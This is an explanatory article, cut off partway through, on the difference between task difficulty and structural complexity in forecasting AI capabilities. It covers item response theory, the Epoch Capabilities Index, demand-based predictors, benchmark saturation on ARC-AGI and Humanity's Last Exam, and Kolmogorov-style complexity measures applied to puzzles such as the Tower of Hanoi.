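# Task difficulty and task complexity in forecasting what AI systems can solve

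## What difficulty and complexity mean

The difficulty of a task is how likely a given solver is to fail at it. The complexity of a task is how many parts, steps and dependencies it has. People who forecast what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do rely on both ideas and often treat them as the same thing.

A task's difficulty can differ greatly from its complexity. Sorting a million customer records by surname takes many steps but is easy. A standard sorting method needs about 20 million comparisons between pairs of records, and a cheap laptop gets through them in about a second without a mistake. Finding a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim in algebra about which formulas one can run backwards, from outputs to inputs, was far harder, although the answer is short. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) dates the conjecture's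 current form to 1939. Nobody produced a counterexample for 87 years, until the mathematician Levent Alpöge found one with an AI model in July 2026 and posted it on social media. It consists of three short expressions, and the mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), called checking it "an extremely quick verification".

### Difficulty needs a solver and a budget

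A task is a kind of work with a success criterion, such as solving Sudoku puzzles, and an instance is one case of it, such as one grid. The solver is whoever or whatever makes the attempt: a person, a program, or a program with tools. The budget is what the solver may spend in time, money, computation or number of tries. Difficulty is a number that belongs to all of these together:

difficulty (task, solver, budget) = 1 − probability that the solver succeeds within the budget

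The probability refers to an instance drawn from a stated collection, since a newspaper's Monday and Saturday Sudokus differ in difficulty. It is also defined only for a particular solver, since long division is harder for a seven-year-old than for a calculator.

Tasks do not have the same order of difficulty for people and AI systems, so human difficulty and AI difficulty need separate names. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested language models on the small chores that behavioural economists pay volunteers to do in experiments. The models scored 100% on adding three small numbers and 94.1% on decoding letters with a lookup table, but they struggled to count the zeros in a large grid. Economists had regarded addition as more demanding for people than counting zeros.

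Difficulty depends as much on the computation available as on the solver. Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a longer chain takes more computation. *LLM Complexity* (2026) plots a model's accuracy against the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it uses, and measures difficulty as the area above the curve. The area is small when a model gets a task right after a few tokens, and large when accuracy rises slowly or not at all. The resulting rankings of tasks agreed closely across different families of models, so AI difficulty has some stability from one model to the next.

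Tight limits on memory or time can also make a task difficult for reasons that have little to do with the task. This can happen when testing agents, which are language models that repeatedly run a command, read the result and pick the next command. A benchmark is a fixed set of instances with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guideline for people who write tests for agents, warns that when memory or time is scarce, an agent can pass on one machine and fail on an almost identical one.

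Solvers also change. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones. The same task can therefore be difficult for one model and easy for its successor a few months later. According to the guideline, many tasks that seemed reasonable for an earlier edition of one agent benchmark would have been too easy by April 2026.

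### Structural complexity belongs to the task

Structural complexity stays put when the solver changes. It is a count of what the task contains: its parts, the steps from start to finish, and the dependencies, meaning the places where one step needs the result of another. (Computational complexity, a separate idea from computer science, concerns how the time or memory a problem needs grows with the size of the input.)

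Since structural complexity and difficulty can vary separately, there are four combinations.

| | Low difficulty for the solver named | High difficulty for the solver named |
|---|---|---|
| **Low structural complexity** | Adding three small numbers. Solver: a current language model, in one reply. | Giving a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. Solver: mathematicians without AI, from 1939 to 2026. |
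| **High structural complexity** | Sorting a million records. Solver: a laptop with a sorting program, in a few seconds. | Directing a driver across a large, unknown city in a foreign language. Solver: a beginner in the language, with no time to plan. |

A new solver can change a task's column but not its row. With a fluent local in the passenger seat, the directions become easy, but the city has just as many streets. The counterexample is in the upper row because both the question and the answer are short. Someone might have to search an enormous space of formulas to find it, but the size of that space doesn't affect the row.

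### Where the distinction comes from

Researchers on human work and learning wanted to know what makes one job more demanding than another, regardless of who does it. *Task complexity* (Wood, 1986) describes every task in terms of products (what the work should yield), acts (what someone has to do) and information cues (what that person has to take in while doing it). Component complexity is the number of distinct acts and cues. Coordinative complexity comes from the relations among acts, cues and products, such as which act must come before which. Dynamic complexity comes from changes in those relations during the work. Assembling a flat-pack bookcase has some component complexity, because it involves assorted screws and panels, and some coordinative complexity, because the back will not slide in once the top is on. It has almost no dynamic complexity, unlike work in a restaurant kitchen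 on a Saturday night, which has a great deal.

Wood's first measure counts *distinct* acts. Sorting a million records repeats the same two acts, comparing and moving, millions of times, so by this measure it is hardly more complex than sorting ten. It is far more complex if every step counts, so a forecaster who calls a task complex has to say what they counted.

Campbell (1988) also did not list length among the factors that make a task complex. *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* (Chen, Paas and Sweller, 2023) summarises his factors as the number of possible ways to reach the desired outcome, the number of desired outcomes, the number of outcomes that conflict with one another, and how clear the connections are. By these criteria, a long walk along a single marked road is simple, while planning even a small wedding for two feuding families is complex.

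The clearest distinction between the two words came from language teaching. Robinson (2001), in *Task complexity, task difficulty, and task production*, treated complexity as a property of the task and difficulty as dependent on the learner. The study tested how complexity affects difficulty with a map task, in which one person gave directions and another followed them, in a simple version and a more complex one. On the complex version, speakers used a more varied vocabulary but were less fluent, listeners checked more often that they had understood, and learners rated the task as more stressful. So although the two concepts are distinct, greater complexity did increase difficulty.

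Robinson (2003), in *The Cognition Hypothesis, Task Design, and Adult Task-Based Language Learning*, uses complexity to help explain why the same learner does better on a small map of a familiar area than on a large map of an unknown one. Difficulty helps explain why two learners perform differently on the same map, because one has a better memory or is less anxious. Robinson's "difficulty" is perceived by the learner, whereas a failure rate is recorded by an observer, but both vary with the person.

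The strongest reason to distinguish complexity from difficulty is to avoid circular reasoning. If people call a task complex because many fail at it, they can't then use its complexity to explain the failures. In *Beyond Psychometrics*, Beckmann, Birney and Goode (2017) criticise this reasoning in their own field, the psychology of how people control simulated systems. They define complexity as a judgement made before anyone tries the task, based on an analysis of the task and the circumstances, and difficulty as a statistic gathered afterwards.

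Their running example is a small system in which a few inputs affect a few outputs through hidden links. Earlier studies had shown that people learn less about the links, and control the system worse, when its labels describe a cherry tree (light and water in, cherries and beetles out) than when the same equations are presented as an anonymous machine with dials A, B and C. People bring expectations about trees and have to unlearn the wrong ones. Beckmann and colleagues would count such labels as a source of complexity because they change the mental work the task requires. If structural complexity covers only the system's own parts and links, the labels make the task more difficult but not more complex.

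The strongest objection to any purely structural measure is that what counts as one part depends on what the solver knows. Someone learning the alphabet has to remember the word "dog" as three separate letters, while a reader remembers it as a single word. Chen and colleagues count 15 symbols that a novice must hold in mind at once to solve 3x = 9 with understanding, and far fewer for anyone who has done algebra. They conclude that complexity depends on the person's knowledge as well as the material, but they too distinguish it from difficulty. Their example is learning the symbols of the periodic table, which is difficult because there are many symbols but not complex because each can be learned on its own.

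Beckmann and Goode (2017), in *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, interpret the same fact differently. They say that when prior knowledge lets people skip steps, the task has turned out less difficult than its complexity suggested, and that this mismatch is itself informative. Their approach is better for forecasting, because a measure that needs the solver's knowledge as an input can't be used for a system that nobody has built yet. The objection is still partly right, since any count of parts depends on how finely someone divides the task, and two analysts may reasonably divide it differently.

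Beckmann and Goode compared how well 294 students controlled four simulated systems. The total numbers of variables and links were poor guides to complexity. The largest number of influences on any single output was a more promising measure, since it is roughly how much a person has to keep in mind at once.

Researchers still use these terms inconsistently. Chen and colleagues cite a review that found 24 distinct definitions of task complexity. *LLM Complexity* uses "complexity" to mean accuracy relative to tokens used, which is difficulty as defined above. Researchers who study how people learn movements do the reverse and use "difficulty" for something close to structural complexity. For example, *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* adopts a distinction between "nominal" and "functional" difficulty, in which nominal difficulty is the inherent demand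 of a task, regardless of who performs it.

### Why forecasters need a bridge

Anyone can assess a task's complexity by inspecting its structure before any system has tried it, but difficulty can be measured only from attempts. Someone forecasting whether AI will solve a task it has never faced therefore has information about the task's complexity but needs information about its difficulty.

Teachers face the same problem when they plan a course before meeting the class. Robinson advised them to order tasks by complexity, because motivation and anxiety are often impossible to diagnose before learners start work. This is reasonable for a syllabus, which a teacher can adjust once the course begins, but a forecaster has to estimate how much a given amount of structural complexity lowers a particular solver's chance of success.

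A task's size alone is an unreliable guide to the ability it requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise of ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten answers are right. A solver that gets each sum right 95% of the time, independently, completes the whole exercise correctly about 60% of the time. The exercise is more difficult than a single addition, but it doesn't require a better grasp of arithmetic. The benchmark guideline doesn't count size alone as real difficulty: "Real difficulty is conceptual." This is one reviewer's judgment from experience, not a measured result. The same reviewer admits that testing a task on models often shows that what seemed hard is easy, or the reverse, so forecasts based only on inspecting a task should be treated with caution.

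Zhou and colleagues developed a method for predicting whether an AI system will solve an instance by comparing the instance's demands with the system's abilities. They wrote 18 rubrics, each of which rates one demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field or volume, on a scale from 0 to 5 or more. A language model applies the rubrics to the instance before any system attempts it. Each system's abilities are measured on the same scales by testing it on a large set of rated instances. Suppose a system has abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) on four scales and a new instance has demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The demand exceeds the ability on the second scale, so the prediction is failure, and the comparison also shows where the system falls short.

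A statistical model learns from past results how demands translate into success. Across 15 language models and 63 tasks, this approach predicted success on individual instances better than methods that used the raw text, with the greatest advantage on tasks and benchmarks the predictor had not seen. This is good evidence that one can say something useful about difficulty in advance. But the method is limited for forecasting in two ways. Only one of the 18 scales, volume, counts a task's parts, so most of the prediction's inputs measure something else. And a system's ability profile comes from testing it, so the method carries over to new tasks for an existing system, but someone forecasting what the systems of 2028 can solve would also have to guess their profiles.

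### "Hard but not complex"

A popular slogan is that AI can do hard tasks but not complex ones. AI World's *AI can perform hard but not complex tasks* (2025) is a typical example. In the article, "hard" tasks require high skill under clear rules, as in chess or Go. In "complex" tasks, everything depends on everything else and small changes have large, unpredictable effects, as in managing a team or releasing new software without breaking the services that rely on it. The article contains no experiment, so it is not evidence for the slogan.

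In the terms above, "hard" means high human difficulty, and "complex" mostly means Wood's coordinative and dynamic complexity. The article's examples do not fit this distinction neatly. The value of a stone in Go depends on the stones around it and changes with every move, so Go has plenty of interdependence, yet by the article's own account AI has mastered it. Perhaps AI cannot handle the software release because its rules are unwritten and its failures surface late, rather than because it has many dependencies.

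A fair test would use pairs of tasks that skilled people fail equally often, with equally clear rules and equally quick feedback. One task in each pair would have many more dependencies. The same agent would attempt both on the same budget. If the slogan is right, the agent should do markedly worse on the task with more dependencies.

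## How difficulty is measured and how benchmarks select for it

A fair test of that slogan requires matching two tasks for difficulty. Comparing raw failure rates isn't enough, because they depend on who attempted each task as well as on the task itself. A maths question that 60% of school pupils fail may well be easier than one that 30% of professors fail. Educational testers have long had this problem, because pupils often take different tests, and people who evaluate AI have borrowed their solution.

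### The Rasch model

The Rasch model, which takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, gives each solver one number, its ability, and each task one number, its difficulty. The chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, which is 0 for a 50% chance, about 1.1 for 75%, about 2.2 for 90%, and about −1.1 for 25%. When a solver's ability equals a task's difficulty, the log-odds are 0, so the solver succeeds half the time. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so each number is meaningful only relative to the others.

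The Rasch model is the simplest member of item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate abilities and difficulties together from a table of successes and failures. Suppose that three invented systems attempt many instances of three tasks, with these success rates:

| | Translating a sentence | Solving a crossword clue | Reading a clock face |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 75% | 50% | 25% |
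| System B | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| System C | 50% | 25% | 90% |

Systems A and B fit the Rasch model exactly. B is better at every task, but for both systems the log-odds of success fall by 1.1 from translation to crosswords and by another 1.1 from crosswords to clocks. The model's great attraction is that, when it fits, the gaps in difficulty between tasks don't depend on which system is tested.

System C, which perhaps learned mostly from photographs, does not fit. A simple way to estimate a task's difficulty is to take the average log-odds over all three tasks and subtract the average for that task. The answer now depends on which systems the tester included:

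| Systems tested | Translation | Crossword | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −1.1 | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| A, B and C | −0.6 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| B and C | −0.4 | +0.7 | −0.4 |

Clock reading goes from the most difficult task to the joint easiest, although the clocks have not changed. Zhou and colleagues see this as a serious weakness of item response theory when the solvers are AI systems. Samples of people stay much the same over time, but the set of AI systems changes every few months, and the difficulty estimates change with it.

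The model also can't assign a difficulty to a task that every solver always gets right. The odds of success become infinite, so a tester learns only that the task's difficulty is below the weakest solver's ability.

### People and machines rank tasks differently

System C is an exaggeration, but human and AI solvers do differ in this way. *Artificial Effort*, a May 2026 study, ran 23 language models on eight tasks, 20 times each. The models added perfectly but averaged 27.2% on counting the zeros in a grid of 150 digits and 37.0% on copying nine symbols such as slashes and brackets. The study did not test people, so the comparison with them relies on economists' opinion of the tasks, which is believable but still an assumption. The reversal is a small case of Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often do easily what people find hard, and vice versa.

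Some of the difficulty came from the token limit and the format. Each model received a picture of the page and had to fit its reasoning and answer into 2,048 tokens, which is tight for a Sudoku (average score 25.0%). Scores also varied widely between models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro counted the zeros correctly 85% of the time, or +1.7 in log-odds, compared with −1.0 for the 23 models pooled. Using the best model for each chore would have given an average score of 93.1%.

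Rankings like these go out of date quickly. In March 2025, Zhou and colleagues described language models as solving extremely challenging college-level maths problems while struggling with some basic arithmetic. Fourteen months later, *Artificial Effort* found no addition errors in any of the models it tested, although each sum had only three numbers of at most three digits.

### One scale for many benchmarks

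A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score so high that it no longer tells them apart. Saturation makes long-run comparisons awkward, because the tests that separated the models of 2023 are useless for those of 2026, and the reverse. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gets round this by linking benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks. The formula is the Rasch model with one extra term, and a whole benchmark takes the place of a single task:

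expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope determines how sharply scores rise as a model's capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (2025).

Once the formula includes slopes, which of two benchmarks is harder can depend on the system's capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08. A model with a capability of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, while a model at 150 should score 72% and 59%. ARC-AGI is therefore harder for the weaker model but easier for the stronger one. This reversal can't happen in the Rasch model, which gives every task the same slope.

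### Predicting success from rated demands

Item response theory assigns a difficulty only after solvers have attempted the task. Zhou and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) avoid that limitation by rating each question's demands on 18 scales before anyone tries it. The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

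A system's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. The estimate uses only that system's own results, so adding other systems to the study doesn't change it. Changing the mix of questions doesn't change it either. Llama scored 62% on the questions used for that estimate. Including each of the hardest ones 500 times would have lowered the score to below 40%, but the ability would still have been 4.3.

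Zhou and colleagues use a statistic called AUROC to measure how well the method predicts success. AUROC is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a question the system got right than to one it got wrong, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaged over 15 language models, with more weight on the stronger ones, it was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 for unfamiliar benchmarks. GPT-4o had the highest AUROC of any one model, at 0.88. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives about 88% "accuracy", but this seems to be the same AUROC, which isn't the percentage of predictions that were right.

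In the paper's supplement, Zhou and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to rate the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5. That single rating reached 0.73 on familiar tasks, compared with 0.84 for the full set of scales. On unfamiliar benchmarks the gap was smaller, about 0.70 compared with 0.75, so the full set of scales loses about half its advantage where a forecaster would most want it.

In another result from the supplement, a predictor that used only how unusual a question was, how long it would take a competent person and how easily a solver could guess the answer reached 0.74. This was slightly better than the overall difficulty rating, even though none of the three is a skill. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the predictor's score fell to 0.64. Zhou and colleagues also found that designers of well-known "reasoning" benchmarks often raised the difficulty by making questions longer or more obscure,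 and rarely by demanding harder reasoning.

The simplest of their predictors uses past successes and failures only to estimate abilities. For each of the 18 scales, it applies the Rasch formula to convert the gap between ability and demand into a probability. It then averages these probabilities with a value for guessability, giving extra weight to low values because one serious shortfall is often enough to cause failure. This predictor reached 0.76, so a good part of the predictive power comes from applying Rasch's idea to 18 gaps instead of one.

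When the method moved from familiar tasks to unfamiliar benchmarks, its AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.06 for older-style models but by 0.05 to 0.11 for models that use a chain of thought. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very difficult questions in their collection, which is plausible. It is still the most worrying result for forecasting, because the method is weakest on the kind of model that now leads the field.

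### Selecting questions that machines fail

Many benchmark designers choose questions that are hard for the AI systems available at the time. For example, experts from many fields wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, and the organisers kept those that leading models got wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes the questions as multiple-choice and short-answer, each with a known answer that is easy to verify but can't be found with a quick internet search.

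Leading models naturally did badly on the exam when it came out in early 2025. A year later, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the top score, 38.3%, according to a University of Sydney article (2026). Later in 2026, Artificial Analysis put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 55.5%. Not every remaining failure shows a lack of ability. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* notes that the model refused to answer 9% of the questions because of Anthropic's safety policies.

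ARC-AGI's designers look for puzzles that machines can't solve, with the added condition that people can. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the organisation that runs the benchmark, states that between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle for the second version, and that each puzzle in the final set was solved by at least two of them. The puzzles that passed this filter aren't necessarily easy for people, since a puzzle could pass even if eight out of ten people failed it.

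The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, using 20 cents of computation per puzzle. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Their budgets may have differed a lot, so the rise doesn't measure progress at a fixed cost.

AI systems solved the third version faster. ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. It replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* reported that people solved the games reliably while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, scored 0.37%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that the record then rose to 7.8%, and that Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.2%. On 17 November, less than eight months after the launch,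 GPT-6.2 scored 100%.

These percentages compare the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline, so they are not success rates. The baseline is demanding, since OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The same article shows how much of the early difficulty came from the test conditions. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% under the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after every action, and 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarise older material. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize responded that a fair comparison needs the same conditions for every company's models. Standard conditions are right for ranking models, but the best available set-up is a better guide to whether AI can do a task.

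Smaller models still fail ARC-AGI-3 almost completely. In the same November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Saturation describes only the leading models' scores, so a saturated benchmark can still be nearly impossible for models that many people use every day.

### Why that kind of difficulty fades

Part of the fading is luck. Suppose designers test a model on 1,000 candidate questions, and it has no chance of answering 600 of them correctly and an even chance on each of the other 400. It fails all of the 600 and about 200 of the 400. The designers keep only those 800 failures, so the model's score on the new benchmark is zero by construction. If they ask it the same 800 questions again, it will get about 100 right, or 12.5%, without having improved.

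When designers select questions that models fail, they also select for weaknesses peculiar to the models they tested. If they had tested only systems A and B from the example above, they would have kept the clock faces as the most difficult task, and system C would later have read 90% of them correctly. Such a weakness may come from too little training on images, or from software that discards a model's notes, and a developer may be able to fix it within months. Questions that many different kinds of solver get wrong should stay difficult for longer.

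*A benchmark is a sensor* points out that, in the ECI formula, a benchmark responds most strongly to improvement when a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Designers who aim just beyond the current leaders are therefore choosing the difficulty at which the next few models' scores will rise fastest. ARC-AGI's slope implies that a model must gain about 13 ECI points to go from an expected score of 20% to 80%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 came out 14 months apart and differ by 20 points, so at that pace the rise takes about nine months. On WeirdML, which has a gentler slope, the same rise takes 35 points, or about two years.

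Once a benchmark is well known, developers also start tuning their models for its leaderboard. The University of Sydney article likens this to students cramming for an exam, and argues that the models get better at the test without gaining the understanding that a student might. Tuning can't fully explain the rise in scores. ARC Prize's team attributed Opus 5's result to stronger logical reasoning, which let it explore and plan more independently in games it had not seen before.

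A very low score at launch is therefore weak evidence of how long a benchmark will stay difficult. Designers who want a difficult benchmark would not have released it in that form if the leading models had scored 60%, so the low score mostly reflects how they chose the questions.

### Does difficulty defined by failure explain anything?

The measures in this section could be called circular, a criticism that Beckmann and colleagues made of their own field. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* acknowledges this circularity in the index, which counts a model as capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks and a benchmark as difficult if capable models score badly on it. Saying that a model failed because the benchmark was difficult therefore seems to explain nothing.

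This complaint is correct about explanation, since a difficulty of 145.4 summarises who failed but not why. Even so, an estimate based on failures can lead to predictions that turn out to be wrong, which an empty definition could not do. In the earlier example, the difficulties from systems A and B, together with system C's results on translation and crosswords, imply that C will read 10% of clock faces correctly. It reads 90%, which shows that one number per system can't describe this group.

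An explanation of a system's failures has to rest on something an observer can assess without looking at those failures, and demand ratings are an attempt to provide this. If a question requires level 4 knowledge of chemistry and the system's ability in chemistry is 2, the gap may explain the failure. A tester can check by giving the system the missing chemistry and asking again. The ratings are only partly independent of the system's failures, because the ability rating of 2 is based on past failures, though on other questions.

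### Do scores measure distances or only an order?

A harder objection is that all these scores rank systems without measuring how far apart they are. If one pupil gets 4 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 6, the second is probably better at maths, but the scores don't show that the second is 50% better. Epoch AI, however, describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

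The steps are equal because the formula assumes that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve apart from its position and slope. If someone stretched the top of the scale, so that the gap from 140 to 150 became twice the gap from 130 to 140, and bent every curve to match, each model would keep its predicted score on each benchmark. No result could therefore show which scale was the true one. The original scale's simpler curves are a good reason to use it, but they are not evidence that capability itself comes in equal steps.

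The choice of scale can make the same progress look steady or explosive. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, a measure based on how long tasks take people. The 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would then correspond to four doublings, or a sixteenfold increase in time horizon.

Demand ratings have the same problem. Except for volume, which follows the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, the scales Zhou and colleagues use have no physical unit, and the spacing of the levels depends on the judgement of the people who wrote the descriptions. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless describe the abilities as lying on a ratio scale, like length or weight, where 4 is twice as much as 2. Their rubrics do improve on item response theory, because they fix what each level means regardless of which systems take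 the test.

How much this matters depends on the forecast. Stretching the scale doesn't affect a prediction that some system will score 80% on a named benchmark by a given date, because the prediction is about the score itself. Nor does it affect a prediction that one model will outscore another. But it can distort claims about how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and reported a smaller acceleration in time horizons later the same year. The acceleration in both measures is some evidence of a real change. However, both depend on which tests people had built by then, and if newer benchmarks mostly test what newer models train for, measured progress can speed up even if AI as a whole is not improving faster.

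## Structural complexity and the puzzles that vary it

Measuring structural complexity doesn't require anyone to attempt the task, so it should be easier than measuring difficulty. But a task's structure has several features that can be counted, and different counts can rank the same tasks in opposite orders.

### What to count

The simplest measure of structural complexity is the number of steps a solver takes, but this depends on the method as well as the task. Someone looking up a name in a phone book can read every page or keep halving the range of pages left to search, which usually takes far fewer steps. Researchers who study planning therefore often use the length of the shortest plan, which is the fewest moves needed to get from the starting position to the goal.

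Plan length doesn't measure branching, which is the number of options at each step. Walking down a corridor of 1,000 doors, each leading only to the next, takes a long plan with no branching. Entering a four-digit PIN takes only four key presses, but each has ten options, so there are 10,000 possible PINs. Plan length also doesn't measure dependencies between steps. Someone addressing 500 envelopes can do them in any order, while someone knitting a jumper has to finish each row before starting the next.

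Description length is a different kind of measure. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. A string of a million a's has a very low K because a one-line program can print it, while a million random coin flips have a K of about a million bits because no program can do much better than list them. *Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (Samiei, Marioriyad et al., 2025) applies this idea to the solutions of problems, using the number of reasoning steps or program length as practical stand-ins. The paper points out that a long input such as "aaaaa..." may be trivial to process, while a short logic puzzle may take many steps of inference.

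Kolmogorov complexity takes no account of how long the program runs. A short program could find the best opening move in chess by playing out every possible game, but it would not finish in the lifetime of the universe. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a version that adds the logarithm of the running time:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of [program length in bits + log₂(running time)] over all programs that print x

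Doubling the running time therefore adds as much complexity as making the program one bit longer. This weighting makes sense for a solver that searches blindly, because each extra bit doubles the number of programs it has to try.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi shows how far these measures can diverge. The puzzle has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, which start in a stack on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

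Before the largest disk can move, the other n − 1 disks have to be on the spare peg. The solver moves them there, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. If M(n) is the fewest moves for n disks, then M(1) = 1 and

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Three disks need 7 moves, 10 disks need 1,023, and 20 disks need 1,048,575. Five lines of Python can print every move for any number of disks:

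```
def solve(n, start, goal, spare):
    if n > 0:
        solve(n - 1, start, spare, goal)
        print("Move disk", n, "from", start, "to", goal)
        solve(n - 1, spare, goal, start)
```

A solver can also work out any single move directly, using a rule included in *A model of errors in transformers* (2026). The position of the last 1 in the move's binary number, counting from the right, determines which disk moves. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Each disk also goes round the pegs in a fixed order. Someone who knows this can work out move 700,000 without the 699,999 moves before it, while someone moving real disks has to make them all. So even the number of dependencies can vary with the method.

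The table compares two towers with a river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless their own agent is there too.

| | Tower of Hanoi, 10 disks | Tower of Hanoi, 20 disks | River crossing, 5 pairs, boat for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shortest plan** | 1,023 moves | 1,048,575 moves | 11 crossings |
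| **Most options at one step** | 3 | 3 | 175 boatloads, before applying the safety rule |
| **Short description of the solution** | The program above, with n = 10 | The same program, with n = 20 | A list of 11 boatloads |

The taller tower is about 1,000 times as complex as the shorter one by plan length, but the two are practically equal by description length. The taller one is about 10 bits more complex by Levin's measure, because its program runs about 2¹⁰ times as long. The river crossing has by far the shortest plan and by far the most branching.

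### Is difficulty just complexity in the solver's own vocabulary?

A description can be short in one language and long in another, just as the number of parts in the word "dog" depends on whether the solver can read. This suggests that difficulty and complexity might be the same thing, if complexity is always relative to what the solver already knows.

Conditional Kolmogorov complexity gives a precise way to describe how a task's difficulty depends on what the solver knows. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. Let x be a solution and y be everything the solver knows. To produce the solution to a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, someone who knows the method needs only the number of disks and the names of the pegs, while a newcomer also needs the method. On this view, a task's difficulty for a solver is the length of the shortest description of the solution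 given what the solver already knows, and people and AI systems find different tasks difficult because they know different things.

José Hernández-Orallo developed a related theory in *The Measure of All Minds* (2017). He measures a task's difficulty by the complexity of the simplest way of acting that performs it well enough. Like Levin, he counts both the length of its description and the computation it requires. Unlike item response theory, this measure doesn't need a population of test-takers.

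On this theory, practice makes tasks easier because it adds to the solver's vocabulary. A local can easily direct a driver across a city because "take the ring road to the stadium" stands for dozens of turns. The theory also explains why a short answer can be hard to find. A random 40-bit password is only about eight letters and digits long, but there are about a trillion possibilities, and each additional bit doubles that number.

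However, it has two serious problems. The first is that it is hard to measure. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every input, and nobody can list everything a language model has learned. A researcher could try to infer the model's vocabulary from the tasks it fails, but that would be the circular reasoning that Beckmann and colleagues criticised.

The other problem is that a solver can know a method perfectly and still make mistakes carrying it out. Plenty of people know how to do long multiplication but would get the product of two 12-digit numbers wrong. If difficulty were only the length of the missing description, a solver given the complete method should rarely fail. Researchers at Apple tested a close version of this prediction.

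### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The Apple experiment followed an influential study of earlier models, *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023). The study represented multiplication problems and logic puzzles as graphs, with a node for each intermediate result and an arrow for each dependency. Accuracy fell steeply as the graphs grew, and GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. These results are dated, because later models have had far more training in working through problems step by step.

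Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, asked whether a long chain of thought removes the problem. They chose four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, n disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding or jumping into a single empty space. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
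- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time. The number of moves grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks.
- In River Crossing, the number of crossings also grows roughly in proportion to the number of pairs.

Shojaee and colleagues mainly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. They collected 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size and allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move, and an attempt failed if it contained a single illegal move.

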